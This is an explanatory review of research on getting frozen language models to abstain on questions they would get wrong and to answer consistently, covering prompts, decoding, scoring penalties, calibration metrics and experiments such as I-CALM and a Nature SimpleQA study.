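# Can a language model be made consistent and uncertainty-aware without retraining?

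## What can be changed in a language model without retraining it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's continuations resemble a large body of human writing, and every later answer depends on those weights. Retraining requires computing power, data and access to the weights. Many companies keep the weights private, and their customers send text to the model and receive text back. A model is called frozen when its weights stay fixed, and most users only ever use frozen models.

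Frozen models are known to give false answers in the same fluent tone as true ones, and sometimes to answer a question differently when somebody rewords it. A user can ask for better behaviour in plain language or filter the output. The question is whether these measures make the model abstain (decline to give a definite answer) on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and whether they make its answers agree with one another. The cause of any improvement also matters. A model may abstain because its internal activity reflects weak knowledge, or only because the instruction made "I don't know" a more likely output.

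### How a frozen model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the steps. The network takes the context, meaning all the text so far, and compresses it into one long list of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

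P(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

In this formula, zᵥ is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at T = 1, and 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 0.5.

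At each step, the model outputs this whole set of probabilities. A separate procedure, decoding, picks one token and adds it to the context, and the model then computes the probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, and Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. Most systems first discard the least probable tokens, keeping either the k most probable (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to, say, 95% (top-p). Without this cut, if implausible tokens together held 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text would almost certainly contain at least one, and the model would generate everything after it from a context containing that mistake.

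No step in this loop compares a statement with the world. As Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability means typical, not correct.

### Where one can intervene

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, groups the ways of controlling a model without retraining into prompting, changes to its internal activity, and decoding. Filtering finished answers is a fourth way.

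The prompt is the part of the context that the user or developer writes. Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the software resends with every request because a frozen model retains nothing between conversations. A prompt changes the probabilities of all later tokens but leaves the weights fixed. Prompting costs almost nothing and works on any model, but Wang and colleagues stress that small changes in wording can shift performance substantially.

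Decoding acts on the token probabilities after the network has computed them. Besides setting the temperature, a developer can forbid tokens by setting their probability to zero, which guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth. How much of this an outsider can do depends on the company that provides the model. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), who studied prompts for abstention in *I-CALM*, wanted token probabilities from three models but could get them from only one.

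With repeated sampling, a developer asks the model the same question several times, compares the answers, and shows one only if enough of them agree. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, describes a family of such methods, which treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Ten samples require roughly ten times as much computation as one, and these methods don't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

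Anyone who can run a model's weights on their own machines can also use activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did this with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They took 50 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the internal activity over each group and used the difference between the averages as a "confidence" vector. Adding or subtracting this vector on 500 new questions moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%.

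That is a very large effect on how often the model abstains. The effect on which questions it picks was much weaker: with the model answering 93% of the questions, 53.7% of its answers were right, and with the model answering only a third of them, 59.2% were. (Wang and colleagues also list ROME, a technique for rewriting individual facts. It edits the weights, so a model treated with it is no longer frozen.)

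### Not knowing the answer, and there being none

"I don't know" can be the right reply either because the model hasn't learned the answer or because the question leaves out information needed to answer it. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is on record, but a given model may not have learned it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, so more knowledge would not help the model answer.

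AbstentionBench, a test built from 20 datasets, covers six situations in which it is wrong to give a definite answer: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer has changed since training, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. The changed answer is a borderline case, because an answer exists and the model just hasn't learned it.

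A model that is good at answering medical questions can still fail to recognise when a question has no answer. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports results on a set of medical multiple-choice questions that includes 162 whose correct option is "I don't know or cannot answer". OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the answerable questions right but chose "I don't know" on only 8.6% of those 162, without having been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. The paper also cites earlier results for the older GPT-4o, which recognised 3.7% of such questions with a plain prompt and 44.4–51.8% with prompts that gave the warning. The prompt's wording therefore matters a great deal, though GPT-4o still missed about half of these questions when warned.

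A model's internal activity contains some information about whether a question can be answered. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a single direction in this activity that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and pushing the activity along it made models abstain. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models and tested them on other datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one (0.5 is guessing). When the questions in the training and test datasets were unanswerable for the same reason, AUROC was 0.77–0.97 for mathematics problems with missing information and 0.77–0.90 for questions about a text passage. These signals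 are about the question, so they do not show that a model can detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer a well-posed factual question.

### What it means for a model to agree with itself

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency. For a frozen model, it helps to distinguish consistency across repeated runs, rephrasings and related questions, because each calls for a different remedy.

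If the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, the cause is usually random sampling during decoding. Greedy decoding removes this randomness. Novikova and colleagues caution that measuring consistency at a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it is in use, because the high temperature makes it produce tokens it would normally avoid.

Even with randomness turned off, a model can answer differently when a question is rephrased. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several checked paraphrases of each question, using deterministic decoding. Average accuracy mostly moved by no more than five percentage points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. But in the worst case, 47% of the paraphrase sets produced conflicting results from the same model.

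Related questions can test whether a model's answers are logically consistent. A model that labels a statement true should label its negation false, and one that ranks the Nile as longer than the Amazon, and the Amazon as longer than the Danube, should not rank the Danube as longer than the Nile. But the model computes each answer separately, and nothing in the decoding loop makes the answers consistent.

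In all of these cases, answers can agree without being correct. A model can repeat the same error under every phrasing of a question, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would be perfectly consistent.

### Measuring whether abstention hits the right questions

That last model would also make no errors. We therefore learn little about abstention from counting errors unless we know what the model would have answered if it had not abstained. To find this out, Zong and colleagues first let the model answer or abstain, then ask for its best guess whenever it abstains. The method works only for questions that have an answer, because any guess at an unanswerable question is wrong.

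Take 100 such questions, of which a model forced to answer gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Now a prompt makes it abstain on 30 of the 40 it would get wrong and on 10 of the 60 it would get right. It answers 60 questions, so its coverage is 60%. Ten of those 60 answers are wrong, an error rate among answers of 16.7%. Error capture is the share of would-be errors that the abstentions caught, 30 out of 40. Correct-answer retention is the share of would-be correct answers that the model still gives, 50 out of 60. Adding the last two and subtracting 1 gives the targeting score:

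J = error capture + correct-answer retention − 1 = 0.75 + 0.833 − 1 ≈ 0.58

Statisticians use the same quantity, Youden's J, to rate medical tests, with abstention in the role of the test and a wrong answer in the role of the disease. A score of 1 means perfect aim, and 0 means that abstention has nothing to do with error. Suppose that instead of using the prompt, somebody picks 40 of the 100 questions at random and blanks out the answers:

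| | Abstention from the prompt | Abstention at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 50 | 36 |
| Wrong answers given | 10 | 24 |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate among answers | 16.7% | 40% |
| Error capture | 75% | 40% |
| Correct-answer retention | 83.3% | 60% |
| J | 0.58 | 0 |

Random blanking cuts the number of wrong answers from 40 to 24, which could be reported as a 40% reduction in errors even though it involves no judgement. The error rate among the answers given exposes this problem, but it can mislead in another way. If a prompt makes the model so cautious that it gives only one answer, and that answer is right, the error rate is zero and error capture is 100%, but retention is only 1 in 60 and J is 0.017.

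Kumaran and colleagues report a real case much like the example. GPT-4o, forced to choose among four options on 1,000 factual questions, got 63.7% right. When the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining and advised caution, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on 56.6%. Wrong answers fell by almost two thirds, mostly because GPT-4o answered fewer questions. The error rate among the questions it answered fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%. If GPT-4o gave the same answers as before wherever it did answer, error capture was about 63%, retention about 47%, and J about 0.1. That assumption is roughly true, since its preferred option stayed the same on 82% of the questions.

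### Confidence and calibration

Instead of a yes-or-no decision to abstain, a model can supply a probability that its answer is right, either computed from token probabilities or written out in words. The probabilities are calibrated if they match the facts: of the answers given at 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into K bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

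ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

N is the number of answers and nₖ the number in bin k. Zong and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, other researchers use bins with equal numbers of answers, and the result depends somewhat on that choice. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

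Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but they measure different things. If the model from the example attaches 60% confidence to all 100 forced answers, and 60 are right, its ECE is a perfect 0 and its Brier score is 0.24. But the confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain, because it is the same for every answer. Suppose the model instead gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. The ECE is still 0, but the Brier score drops to 0.15, and withholding the low-confidence half gives a J of 0.625. The confidence below which the model should abstain depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

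### Knowledge or wording

The idea that language models can partly judge whether their own answers are true goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had Anthropic's models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They found that the estimates were informative, and that they were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples.

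The GPT-4o experiment is consistent with this, and also shows that a model can have a good uncertainty signal but make little use of it when abstaining. When GPT-4o had to answer every question, the probability it gave to its chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. That probability also predicted its later abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Abstention therefore drew on something like knowledge, but only loosely, and its J was only about 0.1. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. It therefore mixed abstaining because the model didn't know the answer with abstaining because no option seemed correct.

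A prompt's wording can also produce abstention by itself. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic problems, and models chose it on many problems that they solved without it. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which tests a prompt for self-questioning, accordingly does not claim that the model has human-like introspective access to its own knowledge. A meaningless extra option is an easy control for any experiment of this kind. If the model picks it about as often as it picks "I don't know", the abstentions are weak evidence of uncertainty.

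## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

The prompt that advised GPT-4o to be cautious did not specify how sure the model should be before answering. A developer can be more exact by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They argue that models guess because developers grade them in a way that rewards guessing, and that stating a penalty changes the incentive. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

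### Why models guess

Pretraining, the first stage of training, leaves gaps in what a model knows. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that such gaps lead to errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. They test this classifier on a mixture of valid statements from the training text and random false ones, half of each, and show that

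error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's total probability for the statements above the cutoff differs from their frequency in the training text. The last two terms are usually small, because false statements far outnumber valid ones (each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones) and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if valid and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model will generate many false ones. For facts without any pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

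OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that these errors are not inevitable, because later training could replace them with abstentions. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, language models rate replies on a ten-point scale, with 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors. An invented answer can therefore still score higher than an honest "I don't know". Ranking models by accuracy can also favor the less reliable one. On one test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini was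 slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini but made more than three times as many errors.

Developers consult such scores when they choose training data and methods, so a frozen model may already tend to guess before anyone writes a prompt. The *Nature* article argues that the scores have this effect on models but doesn't test it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) provide some direct evidence in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with nearly identical settings apart from the penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty equal to the reward for a right answer, it abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its errors fell below 2%. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that the grading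 rule alone can determine whether a model learns to guess.

### The confidence above which answering pays

Suppose a right answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −L. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging p(1 + L) > L gives

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. An answer given at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 at penalty 1, 0.2 at penalty 3, and −1.0 at penalty 9.

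One can also reward abstention instead of punishing errors. Write t for the threshold L / (1 + L), and give 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives back 1, 0 and −L, so both versions call for the same decisions. (Zong and colleagues' I-CALM prompts, the subject of the next section, combine a reward for abstaining with written norms.)

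The average score over a whole test also has a simple form:

average score = coverage × (accuracy among answers − t) / (1 − t)

The score is positive only if the share of the model's answers that are right exceeds t. If 80% of its answers are right, the score is positive with a penalty of 3 and negative with a penalty of 9, however many questions it skips.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in testing, but the examiner usually applies the penalty afterwards without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

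### The experiment on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, such as in which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all of them. The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5, so the exact OpenAI version is uncertain. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

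In one condition, the models received only the question. In the other, a bracketed note after the question stated the rule in the form of a reward. For penalty 3, the note had an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below 75%, and stated that an abstention would count as 75% correct, so the model did not have to derive the threshold. For penalty 0, the instruction was never to abstain.

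Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple check on the output. The model answers the question twice, independently, then receives both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". The check needs three requests instead of one. Other rules based on repeated sampling are covered later, with the methods that use something outside the model to decide whether to show an answer.

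At penalty 1, where the score is simply the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the results were:

| Model | Question only | Rule stated | Check only | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score, whereas abstaining at random would have shrunk it towards zero. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, which means that its wrong answers fell by 13 more per 100 questions than its right answers did. The instruction therefore did more than make the model answer fewer questions, although the gain was small for Gemini 3 Pro.

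The check clearly helped more than the instruction for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about as much for the other two models. When the check was already in place, the instruction added only 0.02 to 0.05. The two methods probably catch many of the same errors.

### What the check does to accuracy

When the models saw only the question, the check lowered plain accuracy for every model: from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who ranks methods by accuracy would reject the check.

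The same figures can be used to measure how well the check separated wrong answers from right ones. Subtracting the penalty-1 score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. Without the check, GPT-5 answered 49% of questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, and abstained on 7%. With the check, it answered 42% correctly and 14% incorrectly. The check therefore withheld about two thirds of the wrong answers and one seventh of the right ones, which gives a targeting score (J) of about 0.54 on the questions GPT-5 had answered without it. J was also about 0.54 for Gemini 3 Pro, about 0.42 for Grok 4 and about 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o's prompted abstentions in the previous section had a J of only about 0.1, but those questions were multiple-choice, so the comparison is loose.

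Claude Opus 4.5 gained the least, probably because it already abstained on a third of the questions when given only the question. Its remaining errors were presumably ones it was more confident in and more likely to repeat. By default, it tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right. When it was told in the note never to abstain, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which suggests that roughly a quarter of its withheld guesses would have been right, compared with 55% of the answers it gave by default.

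Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the scoring rule removes the reason to reject such a check, because the check then improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different procedure from the one that had lowered accuracy before. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so they replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers, and this raised accuracy by one or two points.

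### Larger penalties

According to Kalai and colleagues, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question, which scores zero.

The columns headed "Rule" below show these scores, which Moon (2026) quotes from the article's extended data in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The other columns can be calculated from the results at penalties 0 and 1, because the researchers collected the answers to the bare questions once and rescored them for each penalty. Rounding makes the calculated values approximate.

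| Model | Penalty 3: question only | Penalty 3: rule | Penalty 3: check | Penalty 9: question only | Penalty 9: rule | Penalty 9: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −1.50 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | −0.31 | 0.0 | −3.5 | −1.34 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −0.1 | −3.7 | −1.19 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.3 | −2.3 | −1.01 | −1.5 |

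Telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer prevented much of the loss for GPT-5 and Grok 4. But for three of the four models, the check alone did better than this instruction alone. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which is consistent with the check being poor at picking out that model's wrong answers.

Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four, responded least to the rule. Its score of −1.50 at penalty 9 means that at least a sixth of all its replies were wrong, since even a model with no right answers would need 16.7% errors to lose 1.5 points per question. Without the rule, 28% of its replies were wrong, so the instruction to answer only above 90% confidence removed at most about 40% of its errors.

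Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 95% when the true chance is 60% will lose points even if it applies the stated threshold correctly. But a model could also estimate its chances reasonably well and fail to compare them with the threshold. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because they did not ask the models for their confidence.

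### Whether models act on the number

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the scoring rule with penalties from 0.1 to 100. They asked the models either to answer and state their confidence or to abstain. The prompt did not mention the threshold. Abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

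They then worked out what each model should have done if its stated confidence were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Gemini 3 Flash made the decision implied by its stated confidence only 40% of the time at penalties of 10 and above. Its average score, divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, was −0.52. When the researchers applied the threshold to its stated confidence themselves, the score rose to −0.17, so the model had lost most of those points by not acting on that confidence. It lost the rest through overconfidence. Its average confidence was 89%, far above its accuracy, and always abstaining would still have scored better. For GPT-5 mini, applying the threshold in the same way raised the score from −0.54 to −0.09.

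Mohamadi and colleagues found that 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, similarly failed to respond to penalties for wrong answers on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. With penalties from 1 to 100, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

These results seem to conflict with the *Nature* experiment, where abstention rose. The wording may explain part of the difference, because Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold and told the model to abstain below it, whereas the other two groups stated the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. The questions also differed, since SimpleQA tests isolated facts while most of the other tests require reasoning, and a model may be less likely to withhold an answer it has just reasoned its way to. No experiment has varied these two factors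 separately on the same models.

Moon came closest to repeating the *Nature* experiment, using its exact wording but much smaller models. The main tests used 500 factual questions and 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from successive stages of training. With no rule in the prompt, the models abstained on an average of 4% of questions. This rose to 24% when the prompt stated a threshold of 50%, but was 20% at a threshold of 75% and 19% at 90%. Adding a rule therefore made the models abstain more often, but raising the threshold made them abstain slightly less often.

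Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" had a far larger effect, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. But with this line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so a developer who tested only one threshold could easily have thought the model was following the rule. Abstention can also be high when the threshold is low. Moon notes that Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%.

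Comparing a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds is a stricter test. A model that declines a question at the 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, unless the rule itself has changed the model's confidence. The small models violated this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version of the OLMo 3 model did so on 40%.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate their own confidence. Moon showed each model its earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure of how closely the decision followed the threshold, where 1 means applying the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A somewhat larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46. It could compare two numbers in a prompt but did not make the same comparison for its own answers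 to ordinary questions, where raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points, with the "I abstain" line included.

The four models in the *Nature* experiment responded better than these small ones. On a sample of 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, none of the four small models that Moon tested abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Not all open models score low, though. OLMo 2 32B, with 32 billion weights, scored +0.33 at penalty 3 on the main questions. The *Nature* results are the better guide to current frontier models, but they come from models released in 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

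### Who would state the cost

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. A developer could put a penalty in the system prompt, but the same penalty would then apply to every question. The article contrasts an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a false capacity limit for an elevator. A mistake about the same fact can also matter more in some situations than in others. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a birthday, which is usually trivial but can matter a great deal when a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment.

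Scoring every reply as right, wrong or abstaining also leaves no category for hedged answers. A reply that begins "I would guess" can give the user the likely answer and a warning that it may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that future tests should account for such wording.

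## The I-CALM experiments with payoffs, stated confidence and norms

A developer can also encourage abstention by rewarding it. I-CALM, a prompt by Zong and colleagues, combines such a reward with a penalty for wrong answers, a request for a confidence score and a short list of norms.

The user's message lists the payoffs (+1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and +0.4 for replying "I don't know"), followed by an instruction to state a confidence between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. The norms are in the system prompt, which instructs the model to be truthful, treat all topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for its words and their consequences, and honor reason, clarity and understanding.

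The prompt also fixes the order of the reply. The model writes its answer, or "I don't know", before it writes any confidence, so it cannot decide by comparing a written number with a threshold. Any such comparison would have to take place in the network's internal activity or in reasoning before the reply. Zong and colleagues set the reasoning of GPT-5 mini, their main model, to the minimum. (Their appendix lists this model under the identifier of GPT-5.5, so the exact version is uncertain.)

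### Making the model guess after it abstains

When the model replies "I don't know", the prompt requires it to add a best guess and its confidence in that guess. Software would hide the guess from a user, but the researchers grade it to find out whether the abstention prevented an error or withheld a correct answer.

Zong and colleagues describe two stages, but both take place in the same reply. When the model decides whether to abstain, its prompt already contains the instruction to guess afterwards, which may make abstaining more likely. A developer who deleted that instruction to save tokens would be using a slightly different prompt from the one in the experiments.

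The test also assumes that the model's guesses after abstaining are as accurate as its answers would have been. If they were less accurate, the model would seem better than it is at abstaining on questions it would get wrong. One way to check is to compare the total number of errors in its answers and guesses with the number it makes when given only the question.

### Results on PopQA

The main experiments use PopQA, a set of 14,267 short questions about facts such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a prompt that only asked the model to answer the question. With that prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 52% of those answers wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong.

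Per 100 questions, the bare prompt produced about 46 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and I-CALM produced about 36 right and 20 wrong. I-CALM therefore removed roughly three wrong answers for every right answer it lost. The other models showed a similar pattern (coverage for the last three is calculated from the other columns):

| Model | Errors among answers, bare prompt | Errors among answers, I-CALM | Coverage, I-CALM | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | J |
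|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 36% | 56% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 42% | 53% | 65% | 83% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 32% | about 71% | 50% | 88% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 52% | about 45% | 69% | 81% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 71% | about 50% | 56% | 73% | 0.29 |

All five J values are well above zero, so the models did not abstain at random. But they answered too often under the prompt's scoring rule. GPT-5 mini scored 4,823 points with I-CALM, but would have scored 5,707 by replying "I don't know" to every question. Only 64.5% of its answers were right, so an answer scored 0.29 points on average, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. On PopQA, answering scores more on average than abstaining only if more than 70% of the answers are right, and none of the five models reached 70%.

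Zong and colleagues also compared rare facts with common ones, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a fact is. When its guesses counted as answers, GPT-5 mini got 71% of the rare third wrong and 40% of the common third. Adding the norms raised error capture by 17 points and lowered retention by 13 on rare facts, compared with 13 and 9 points on common facts. The net gain was about 4 points in both groups, so the norms made GPT-5 mini more cautious about rare facts but did not improve its choice of which answers to withhold any more than they did for common facts.

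### Simpler methods

A simpler prompt tells the model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know, with no payoffs, confidence score or norms. On PopQA, this instruction cut GPT-5 mini's coverage to 29% and Llama-3-8B's to 0.2%, or about 30 of the 14,267 questions. I-CALM contains almost the same sentence but left Llama's coverage at about 45%, so the rest of the I-CALM prompt made Llama answer much more often.

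Another alternative lets the developer decide which answers to show. The model answers every question, guessing if necessary, and states its confidence. The developer then shows only the answers with the highest confidence. Zong and colleagues set the cut-off to match I-CALM's coverage, so that neither method could gain by answering fewer questions. Ranking by confidence did better for GPT-5 mini, with a J of 0.48 against I-CALM's 0.44, but I-CALM did better for Gemini and Llama.

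The same pattern appeared on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. GPT-5 mini's J was 0.23 with ranking and 0.11 with I-CALM. Gemini's was nearly the same with both, at 0.08 and 0.09, while Llama's was much higher with I-CALM, rising from 0.06 to 0.27. Ranking Llama's answers by token probability did no better, with a J of 0.04.

Llama's result looks less impressive in absolute terms, because 91% of the answers it gave were still wrong. It had the right answer to only about 60 of the 1,000 questions, so its J depends on whether it withheld a few dozen of them. A model with so few right answers can be useless and still score fairly well on J.

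These comparisons suggest that I-CALM is most useful when a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors. If the confidence is informative, as it was for GPT-5 mini, a developer can ask for it and apply a cut-off outside the model. The developer then needs a method for choosing the cut-off, and some methods offer statistical guarantees.

### What each part of the prompt contributes

Zong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see what effect each had. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. Retention and J in the first three rows are calculated from the published rates. All four versions of the prompt allow the model to say "I don't know".

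| Prompt | Coverage | Errors among answers | Error capture | Retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence request only | 86% | 49% | 21% | 94% | 0.16 |
| Payoffs only | 30% | 24% | 87% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Confidence request and payoffs | 68% | 41% | 50% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Confidence request, payoffs and norms (I-CALM) | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |

With payoffs only, the model has its lowest error rate but withholds half of the answers it would have got right. Zong and colleagues conclude that the payoffs make the model abstain and that asking it to state its confidence keeps it from abstaining too often.

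The result for the plain instruction casts doubt on the first half of that conclusion. Coverage was 29% with this instruction, which mentioned no payoffs, and 30% with payoffs only, so the payoffs seem to have added little caution when the model wasn't asked for its confidence. When it was asked, the payoffs lowered coverage from 86% to 68%. The confidence request affected coverage more than the payoffs did, perhaps because it lets the model express doubt without withholding the answer.

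Adding payoffs also reduced the calibration error (ECE) of GPT-5 mini's answers, from 0.23 with the confidence request alone to 0.15. Adding the norms left it about the same. Part of the improvement may come from the model withholding some answers on which it was overconfident. GPT-4o mini remained badly calibrated even with the full prompt (ECE 0.36), because it gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to most of its answers, including many wrong ones.

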